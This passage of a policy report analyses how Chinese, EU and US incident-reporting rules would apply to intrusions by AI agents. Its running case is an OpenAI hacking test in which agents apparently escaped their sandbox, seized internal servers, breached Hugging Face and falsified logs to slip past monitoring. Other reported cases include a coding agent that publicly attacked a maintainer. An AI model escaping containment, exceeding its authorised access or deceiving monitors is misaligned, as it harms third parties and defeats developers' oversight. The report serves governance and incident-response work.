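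Officials may learn more from these requests than they did from the incident reports, because the requests cover how developers isolate and monitor their models. If the companies contest them, the dispute could also lead to the first official answer on the research exemption.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the Digital Omnibus

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their digital products, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They report through an online platform that simultaneously notifies a national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or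 a month after the notification for an incident. Most of the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). If agents escaped from a test through an unknown flaw in a commercial package server, the server's manufacturer might have to report the flaw. But the Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" used it, which raises the same doubt about undirected agents as NIS2 does.

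The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would create a single entry point, run by ENISA, for incident reports under several EU laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If an AI agent stole personal data from a cloud company, the company could report it in one place instead of going separately to a cybersecurity authority and a data protection authority. A developer outside NIS2 would still have no duty to use the entry point. The proposal would take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopted it. The separate AI Omnibus, which the EU had adopted by August 2026, postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems but left the AI Office's new powers intact.

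## United States reporting duties under CIRCIA and state AI laws

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), a broad US incident reporting law, will not bind companies until a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. CISA sent that rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

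A securities rule and a California law on advanced AI are already in effect, and a similar New York law will soon take effect. None of them clearly requires a report when an AI agent breaks into another company's network without injuring anyone.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as CISA proposed to implement it in 2024 | Covered entities in 16 critical infrastructure sectors | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours from payment | No |
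| Securities disclosure rule | Public companies | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding that it is material | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful AI models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | No, due on 1 January 2027 |

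### CIRCIA's proposed rule

CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 and has repeatedly missed its dates for finishing it. Poireault's *US* (2026), a feature for Infosecurity Magazine, lists a legal deadline in October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026. White House review can take up to 90 days, or until 30 December, though the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that many rules clear it in a few weeks. The final text is not public, so the details below come from the statute and the 2024 proposal.

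The proposal would cover organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and information technology, if they are too large to count as small businesses or meet a criterion specific to their sector. It would cover many hospitals and communications providers whatever their size. Poireault quotes an industry estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. AI is not one of the 16 sectors, so most AI companies would presumably fall under information technology.

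The statute defines a cyber incident as an event that actually jeopardises an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. The definition does not require a human attacker. Under the proposal, an incident is "substantial", and so reportable, if it leads to any one of the following:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of the organisation's operations
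- a disruption of its business or of the goods and services it delivers
- unauthorised access through a compromised cloud company, another outside provider or the supply chain

These criteria set no numerical threshold like China's million leaked records. An agent that took administrator control of a company's network and read its files could therefore cause a reportable incident without any outage. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) adds that the affected systems need not be critical infrastructure. A power company would have to report a serious intrusion into its payroll system as well as one into its control room.

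CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline runs from when the organisation reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. Suppose a hospital's software flags odd traffic at 09:00 on Monday, and its staff conclude at 15:00 on Tuesday that an intruder has copied patient files. The report is due by 15:00 on Friday. If the hospital later learns that the intruder was an AI agent on a test run, it would disclose this in a supplemental report.

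The 24-hour deadline for reporting ransom payments would seldom matter here, because an agent that breaks in while pursuing some other task has little reason to demand a ransom.

### What may change in the final rule

CISA held town halls in June 2026 to hear suggestions on "refining the scope and burden" of the proposal (CISA, 2026). Fein and colleagues report that many participants wanted CISA to drop the size criterion, which would leave only the sector-specific ones. Some also warned that the definition of a substantial incident would flood the agency with reports of little value. CISA did not commit to dropping the criterion or changing the definition, but it repeatedly asked speakers for exact wording and objective criteria.

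Narrower criteria could easily exclude intrusions caused by AI agents. If CISA required an outage or a minimum financial loss, the rule would not cover an intrusion in which an agent gained wide access but did little damage. China's rules largely exclude such intrusions.

Companies also complained about having to report one incident to several agencies. CIRCIA exempts an organisation that has already sent a substantially similar report to another federal agency on a similar timetable, if that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. In its proposal, CISA named no existing duty that would qualify. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. Fein and colleagues expect any alignment to be limited,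 because CISA did not commit to revisiting what counts as "substantially similar".

CISA had also invited examples of what would qualify as a substantial incident, according to Crowell & Moring's *DHS Announces Virtual Town Halls on CIRCIA Final Rule*. An example involving an AI agent would settle several of the questions below. But the town halls ended before the Hugging Face intrusion in July, so participants could not have raised it. CISA sent its rule to the White House more than two months after the intrusion and may have added something on agents in that time.

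CISA's voluntary reporting form gives little sign of that. The form, which CISA revised on 9 November, now has a question about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A victim of an agent would probably choose "hacking techniques", which would not distinguish the agent from a human intruder. CISA has not announced whether it will use the same form under CIRCIA.

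### Whether Hugging Face would have had to report

Hugging Face would probably have been a covered entity if the 2024 proposal had been in force in July 2026. It hosts AI models and rents out computing power, so it fits the information technology sector. The small-business limit for software and hosting companies is generally some tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue, which a prominent platform is likely to exceed. If CISA drops the size criterion, Hugging Face would be covered only if it met a sector criterion, such as selling IT services to the federal government.

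The intrusion itself would very likely have been a substantial incident, because the agents breached confidentiality by copying private code and customer data. If Hugging Face formed its reasonable belief on 13 July, when it locked out the last agents, its report would have been due on 16 July, the day it told the public. It would have followed up after learning on 20 July whose agents they were.

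The criterion on outside providers would have given Hugging Face little additional reason to report. The agents launched their attack from a sandbox at the cloud company Modal, but a customer had left that sandbox open, which is not clearly a "compromise of a cloud service provider".

That criterion matters more for Hugging Face's customers. Suppose a large bank kept a private dataset on the platform and the agents copied it. The agents would have reached the bank's information through a compromised hosting provider, which is the situation the criterion describes. The bank could object that the criterion concerns information on its own systems, and that the dataset was on Hugging Face's. CISA would have to decide whether rented storage counts as the customer's system. If it does, one agent's intrusion into a hosting company could produce dozens of reports from customers who would know little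 about the cause.

### Whether OpenAI would have had to report

OpenAI is far too large to be a small business, so the proposal would probably cover it too. But Fein and colleagues describe the duty as applying to an incident "experienced by the covered entity", and it was Hugging Face, not OpenAI, that had its files stolen. CIRCIA therefore does not require a developer to report harm that its agents do to someone else. The same is true of NIS2 and, on their better reading, China's 2025 Measures.

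On OpenAI's own network, its agents gained administrator control of an internal server on 26 June, caused an outage on 4 July, and were discovered on 5 July. If that was a substantial incident, and OpenAI's responders recognised it as one that day, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents first took data from Hugging Face on 11 July. CISA would then have known before the theft that a group of agents had escaped its limits at a major developer.

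CISA probably could not have done much with the notice. On 5 July nobody knew of an outside victim, and a report about a package server would have looked like an internal fault. The takeover of OpenAI's machines on 19 July was more serious and would have been a much clearer case of substantial harm.

OpenAI could have argued that neither episode was a cyber incident, because it ran the agents itself and so they had "lawful authority" on its machines. The better answer is that permission to use a sandbox does not extend to taking over the network around it, and a company would hardly accept the same argument from an employee. But the drafters of the statute had outsiders and disloyal staff in mind, and CISA has not applied the phrase to software that exceeds its owner's instructions.

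### The exception for good-faith testing

CIRCIA's reporting requirement excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner or operator. Congress wanted to spare companies from reporting their own security tests. If a hospital hires a firm to break into its network and the firm succeeds, the hospital does not have to report the break-in.

The exception would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running a genuine security test, but the exception requires a request from the owner of the system that the agents entered, and Hugging Face had made none.

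The exception fits better inside OpenAI's network, because the company owned the systems and had told the agents to hack. But the instructions named one practice program and one flaw for each agent. The package server was not a target, and a "specific request" to attack one machine does not naturally extend to another. The wording also seems to assume that the owner and the tester are separate, but a developer testing its own model on its own machines is both.

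The exception could apply on a narrower version of the same facts. If a developer tells agents to try to escape from a sandbox, and they escape into a part of its network that it had set aside for this purpose, the agents have done what the developer requested. Developers that want to rely on the exception would be wise to write down in advance which systems a test may touch.

### The securities rule on material incidents

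Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, public companies already have to file a public notice within four business days of determining that a cybersecurity incident is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that determination without unreasonable delay.

If a listed company in Hugging Face's position had decided on Thursday 16 July 2026 that the intrusion was material, its notice would have been due on Wednesday 22 July. The notice covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. By that Wednesday the company would have known that an AI developer's agents were responsible, and it would have had good reason to say so, since investors would want to know whom it might sue.

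The rule defines an incident by the danger to the company's own systems or the information on them. If a listed developer's agents harmed only someone else's network, the intrusion would fall outside this definition. If the agents had also compromised the developer's network, the developer would have to judge whether the incident was material, and the prospect of lawsuits or lost customers could matter more than the damage itself. For a very large company, the theft of a few datasets may not be material however it is assessed. Private companies have no duty under the rule.

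### California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has placed the reporting duty on the developer instead of the victim. Under the reporting section, as reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, a "frontier developer" (one that trains AI models with very large amounts of computing power) must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

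The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

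According to a California Assembly bill analysis, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law's drafters therefore foresaw intrusions by AI agents, but required a report only for extremely destructive ones.

An intrusion that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion is reportable only if it qualifies as deception. Even then, the developer need not report deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena found that each of these conditions was open to argument in the case of the July intrusion. When they wrote, in July, it was not known whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

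The evidence of deception is now stronger because the independent investigators reported in August that the agents had falsified some of their logs. The falsified entries were only small tests, but falsifying a log is clearly a deceptive technique against monitoring.

The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply either, because ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading is more faithful to the text.

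The condition on catastrophic risk remains the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider an incident with limited costs and no injuries too remote from mass death or destruction. The law also requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, and a few false log entries are weak proof of that. Some 700 agents jointly attacking a company is arguably good evidence of what a larger group might do to a hospital network, but that evidence comes from the attack rather than the deception. A developer would therefore have defensible grounds for not reporting.

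Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services agreed at a legislative hearing on 10 August that no report was due, according to Mission Local. The investigators published their findings about the logs 16 days later. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for the subject, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

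OpenAI may have contacted the authorities anyway. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the intrusion. The date and content of those communications are not public. When California sued the company in November, it relied on consumer protection and nuisance law (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

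### What a California report would contain

Even if an intrusion were reportable, the report would be very short. SB 53 requires the developer to give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" describing it, and to state whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The required items do not include the victim's name, a description of the sandbox or the agents' instructions. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to.

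Arnold and Llerena think officials would need much more, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressures the task created and how long the company took to notice. They would give the agency the power to decide what reports must include and to investigate.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too, so a company such as Hugging Face could alert the state directly. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

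California could also learn about unreleased models from developers' risk summaries. According to the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. This is the most relevant part of SB 53 because most of the agents in July ran on an internal research model. However, the summaries need not mention any particular intrusion.

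OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. It wants the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including break-ins and access to confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One expert told the reporter that the costs could also hold back smaller competitors. Monitoring would help developers discover incidents, which starts the 15-day reporting period. But monitoring alone would not make a harmless-looking intrusion reportable, because the definition of a critical safety incident would not change.

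Arnold and Llerena propose changing the definition so that developers report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or that expose security failures, even if nobody has been hurt. The July intrusion would meet all three descriptions. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena would reserve short deadlines for the most severe cases and let companies report the rest periodically.

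### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

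Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so a developer that concluded it had no such incident under California's law would reach the same conclusion under New York's and report to neither state. New York's shorter deadline matters only if the developer concludes that it did have one. In that case, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, a report would have been due on 23 July in New York and 4 August in California.

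### The federal AI bills

Members of Congress have put forward three major bills on advanced AI, and at least one would add a reporting duty if it passed. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, includes national standards for incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since released a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and the MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. Evaluations could show that a model tends to break into other systems, but a victim would not learn from them that it had already done so.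 None of the three would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would continue to apply. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

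## Comparing the deadlines and sharing incident information across borders

China gives an ordinary company four hours to report a serious intrusion. The European Union allows 24 hours for a first warning, and the United States has proposed 72 hours. The Chinese report would usually arrive first, but it might not contain the most information. None of the three laws creates a routine way to share reports between Beijing, Brussels and Washington, so what one government learns about an AI agent may never reach the others.

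### One intrusion under three sets of rules

Suppose a cloud platform runs networks in China, has its main EU establishment in Germany and is large enough for CISA's proposed rule to cover its US business. Its staff confirm that an intruder has copied the records of 1.2 million Chinese users and files belonging to European and American customers. The intruder is a group of AI agents that a Canadian developer was testing. The developer realises this and calls the platform on day 7, about as long as Hugging Face had to wait. The platform finishes its response on day 20.

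The table assumes that all three deadlines start when staff confirm the intrusion, that the platform is not critical information infrastructure in China, and that it pays no ransom. The US column follows the CIRCIA statute and CISA's 2024 proposal, but no reports are due under them until a final rule takes effect.

| Time after confirmation | China: to the provincial cyberspace office | EU: to the national CSIRT or other authority | US: to CISA (pending) |
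|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | First report: system affected, type and level of incident, harm so far, measures taken | Nothing | Pending: nothing |
| 24 hours | Nothing new | Early warning: whether the platform suspects unlawful or malicious acts, and whether other countries could be affected | Pending: nothing |
| 72 hours | Nothing new | Notification: severity, impact and any technical traces | Pending: full report, including the weaknesses exploited, the intruder's methods and any clue to who was responsible |
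| 76 hours | Missing details such as the cause, if the official form's 72-hour limit applies | Nothing new | Pending: nothing new |
| Day 7, when the developer calls | Prompt report of the new development | No fixed deadline, unless the authority asks for an update | Pending: prompt supplemental report |
| About day 33 | Nothing new | Final report: likely root cause, countermeasures, cross-border effects | Pending: nothing new |
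| Day 50 | Full summary: cause, harm, who was responsible, lessons | Nothing new | Pending: nothing new |

The platform would also have to give notice under China's Personal Information Protection Law and, if its shares trade in the United States, under the securities rule on material incidents there. Under the GDPR, it generally has 72 hours to notify a data protection authority.

All of these duties fall on the platform, but the Canadian developer might have one too. It would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office if it sold a model with systemic risk in the EU, had signed the Code of Practice and could not rely on the AI Act's exemption for testing. Counting from day 7, its report would be due on day 12. The developer could describe the agents' instructions and the test from its own records, while the platform could only pass on what the developer had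 told it.

### Why the earliest report may contain the least

The three deadlines would rarely start at the same moment. Suppose the platform's security software raises an alert at 02:00 on Monday, and staff confirm the intrusion at 20:00. A strict Chinese official could count the four hours from the alert. The report would then be due at 06:00, 14 hours before staff confirmed the intrusion, and could describe little more than the alert. Under the EU's rules for cloud companies, the 24 hours would start when the platform was reasonably certain of the intrusion, so the early warning would be due at 20:00 on Tuesday. CIRCIA's 72 hours would probably run from the same confirmation and end at 20:00 on Thursday.

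The required contents also differ. A platform in China may leave the cause out of its first report. The EU's early warning is due 20 hours later but requires even less, mainly the platform's suspicions. CIRCIA would require the fullest first report, because the statute calls for a description of the intruder's methods and the defences in place, as far as the company knows them.

China does better later on, because the full summary could give its authorities a good account of the agents' role by day 50 if the Canadian developer cooperates.

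The reporting thresholds matter more than the deadlines. If the agents had copied the records of 300,000 Chinese users and done no other serious harm, the 2025 Measures would probably set no deadline at all. The provincial cyberspace office might then receive no report, even though its deadline is the shortest of the three when one applies. The platform would still have to warn its EU authority, because a cloud company must report any suspected malicious compromise of data, regardless of the amount. It would probably have to report under CIRCIA too, since the proposal sets no numerical minimum.

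Similar-sounding rules can therefore have very different effects. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security policy institute GCSP, groups China's rapid reporting with the California and New York laws and finds a shared principle that companies must not conceal serious AI safety issues. But the two state laws apply to developers and mostly to extreme harm, while China's main duty falls on the organisation that suffered the intrusion. In the example, the Canadian developer could stay silent without clearly breaking any of the three sets of rules.

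### Who may see a report

Reporting an incident to an authority does not by itself warn anyone else. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. The 2025 Measures, NIS2 and CIRCIA are mainly reporting laws, but they differ in how much sharing they allow after a report.

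| | China's 2025 Measures | NIS2 | CIRCIA (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who see the report | The provincial office and, for the two highest levels, the CAC and other provincial departments | The national CSIRT or authority; other affected member states and ENISA where appropriate | CISA and other federal agencies |
| What the public may learn | The Measures require no publication | The authority may inform the public, or make the company do so | CISA must publish anonymised findings every quarter |
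| Route to foreign governments | None in the Measures | Within the EU, and by cooperation with CSIRTs elsewhere | No routine route for full reports |

The Chinese system is the least open. The police publish selected enforcement cases to warn careless companies, but the notices rarely explain an intrusion in technical detail. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the authorities may use information they obtain while protecting networks only for cybersecurity. The law also requires anyone who publishes information about attacks and intrusions to follow state rules, so a Chinese platform would have to be more careful than Hugging Face was about telling the public what happened.

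State secrecy law can completely block the sharing of incident information across borders, because passing state secrets abroad is a crime. An AI agent's intrusion into a power grid or a defence supplier could easily involve classified material. Since 2024, the State Secrets Law has also required state bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not classified but could do harm if it leaked. Even when an intrusion affects an ordinary company, an official would have to consider whether the details are work secrets before sharing them with a foreign counterpart.

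NIS2 requires the most information sharing between countries. If an incident concerns two or more member states, the authority that received the report must inform the other affected states and ENISA without undue delay, while protecting the company's commercial interests and confidential information. In the example, German officials could alert France on the first day if French customers had lost files. Each member state also sends ENISA an anonymised summary of incidents and near misses every three months. NIS2 allows but does not require national CSIRTs to exchange information with their counterparts outside the EU.

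CIRCIA gives reporting companies stronger protections. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and private parties cannot use them as evidence in a lawsuit. Federal and state regulators generally may not take action against a company using information obtained solely through a CIRCIA report. CISA must remove the victim's name before sharing information with infrastructure operators or the public. These protections make it easier for a company to be frank, but an anonymised warning about stolen passwords could easily omit that an AI agent had used them.

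Developers' reports are no easier for outsiders to see. The AI Act requires the AI Office to respect the confidentiality of what it receives, and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion is not public. California exempts developers' reports from public records requests, but from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of them each year.

### Foreign requests for data stored in China

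Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. A company that does so can be fined CNY 100,000 to 1 million, or up to CNY 5 million if the consequences are serious. The Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban.

If California's attorney general sued the Canadian developer and asked the platform's Shanghai office for server logs showing what the agents did, the office would need approval from the Chinese authorities before handing them over. The authorities would decide under any applicable treaty, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. China and the United States have an agreement on legal assistance, but it covers criminal matters, and an intrusion that nobody ordered may not lead to a criminal case.

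It is less clear whether Article 36 covers a report to CISA. CISA is mainly a civilian security agency, but CIRCIA lets it subpoena companies that fail to report, and the Chinese term for law enforcement, 执法, includes administrative enforcement. The article also does not expressly limit the ban to data that a foreign body has requested. A cautious platform would write its American report from records it keeps in the United States and seek approval before attaching any logs from Shanghai.

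The article does not mention private companies, so as written it could allow the platform to compare logs with the developer, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI. But China's separate rules on exporting personal information and important data might require official clearance, and its rules on software flaws could prevent the platform from sharing an undisclosed vulnerability.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

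In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed in writing to establish a channel for AI incidents. They had agreed to start an AI dialogue in May, when President Trump visited Beijing. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, the May agreement was likely to end a two-year freeze on direct talks about AI safety. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials held the first round of the dialogue just before President Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September.

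After the visit, each government published its own list of outcomes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which the two sides agree on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which has nearly the same wording but uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

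Both texts cover the channel in a single sentence, and neither defines an incident, names the agencies that will run the channel or sets a deadline for using it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be and what the governments would tell each other. An intrusion caused by an AI agent might qualify, but nothing in writing requires either government to tell the other about it.

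Both lists included another exchange scheduled for November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and discussed AI. It is unclear whether this counted as the planned exchange or officials met separately. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting was warm but left major disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

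The Shenzhen talks seem to have added only spoken commitments. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules on AI at the same summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. In these remarks, none of the three explained how the incident channel would work.

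There is no public sign that either government has used the channel. That is weak evidence about its value, because the channel is only about ten weeks old and the governments might keep a call secret.

Even with a working channel, officials could share only what they knew. If a US developer's agents copied data from a Chinese hospital, the developer might not tell Washington, and the hospital's report might go no further than its provincial cyberspace office. The officials at both ends of the channel could then be unaware of the incident.

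### Proposals for running the channel

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, had proposed a similar channel after the May summit in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The paper recommends a voluntary line between civilian agencies that carries only technical facts about incidents. The State Department could run the American end with support from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the CAC, which would be useful for agent-caused intrusions because it already coordinates China's incident reports.

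Existing hotlines have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, need 48 hours' notice. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that in 2023 China's military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary about a suspected spy balloon. To make such failures less likely, Elmgren and Koh want officials to use the AI channel for routine exchanges between emergencies. That would keep the staff in practice, although China has also cancelled routine talks during political disputes.

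Their proposal excludes clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state. It would cover accidents and loss of control, but an intrusion caused by an agent can at first look like a deliberate attack. The government receiving the call would have to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls a similar problem with a 2015 agreement against state-backed theft of trade secrets, which depended on "intent" and failed partly because neither side trusted the other to judge it. A developer could make its claim that the intrusion was unintended more credible by handing over the agents' instructions and a record of what they did.

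Timing would also affect whether the other side believed the claim. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal, suggests contacting foreign counterparts through an agreed technical channel before anyone publicly blames a foreign organisation. If a Chinese platform traced an intrusion to a server in Texas, Chinese officials could ask Washington about it before publicly calling it an American attack.

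A hotline deals with the first days after an intrusion, but the cause often emerges later. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* therefore proposes regular meetings modelled on an existing military arrangement for avoiding accidents at sea. Officials would agree on definitions and notification procedures in advance, and review incidents together afterwards. In the cloud platform's case, the review could use the Chinese summary from day 50 and the developer's findings, if both governments were willing to release them.

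Both governments may lack the organisation to share incident information. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but think that waiting for it to improve would take too long.

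Kimmel also asked experts to rate twelve possible topics for US–China talks. The seven former US officials thought only two had a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The six experts from unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll is a weak basis for prediction because it had only 13 respondents, drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials had attended earlier talks and seen many of them fail.

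### Common criteria for escalating an incident

A channel needs a rule for when to use it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed one from AI laws and from reporting systems in fields such as public health and finance. Their framework, which they assessed against the regulations of April 2026, takes an incident through eight tests:

1. Was AI a cause?
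2. Does any exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Did the AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that officials should assess them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
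6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a failure that could occur elsewhere?

The result is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate their response, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is needed. Any event in the third test leads straight to escalation, even without confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

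The third test, loss of developer control, suits agent-caused intrusions well. If the takeover of OpenAI's package server in June 2026 had counted as loss of control, the US government could have warned others before there was an outside victim. But the term would need a practical definition, such as an agent gaining access to a machine outside its assigned environment. Otherwise, a company could treat such an episode as an internal problem.

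The framework also leaves out intent, because investigators can rarely determine it at the start. This avoids the question, raised by the EU's rules, of whether an undirected agent's actions are "suspectedly malicious". The fourth test could connect incidents that look minor on their own, such as the three intrusions by Anthropic's models, whose victims had no way of knowing the incidents were connected.

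Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. None was an intrusion that happened without anyone ordering it. The closest case, which led only to an alert, was an AI coding agent that researched a software maintainer and publicly attacked him after he rejected its work. The researchers acknowledge that different assessors might reach different results.

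*Incident reporting*, a shorter proposal, would have governments tell each other within 48 hours about any AI incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The financial threshold is much lower than the CNY 5 million in China's rules. But the 48 hours would run from the incident itself, so for the July intrusion they would have ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face.

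Governments would also need to describe incidents in the same way. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which sets out 29 criteria, including the AI system involved and the harm it caused. Elmgren and Koh suggest the framework as one possible basis for a US–China notification form. It is not binding and sets no deadline, and China is not an OECD member. A shared form based on it could still improve on China's list of incident types, especially if it included a question about whether a person had directed the agent.

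Countries that agree on a reporting form must still decide which events to report. At a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, summarised in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, participants disagreed over whether an incident must cause proven harm or may include near misses. One recommendation with notable support was to make reporting mandatory for severe incidents and voluntary for the rest. Under that approach, reporting would probably be voluntary if an agent entered a foreign network and left without doing damage.

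### The case for and against wider sharing

Early warning is the best reason to share incident information across borders. An official who had known in June 2026 about the takeover of the German programmers' wiki and the suspected attempts on RubyGems could have advised other platforms to check for unusual automated traffic and replace exposed passwords before the July intrusion. Even a brief warning that didn't explain the cause would have been useful.

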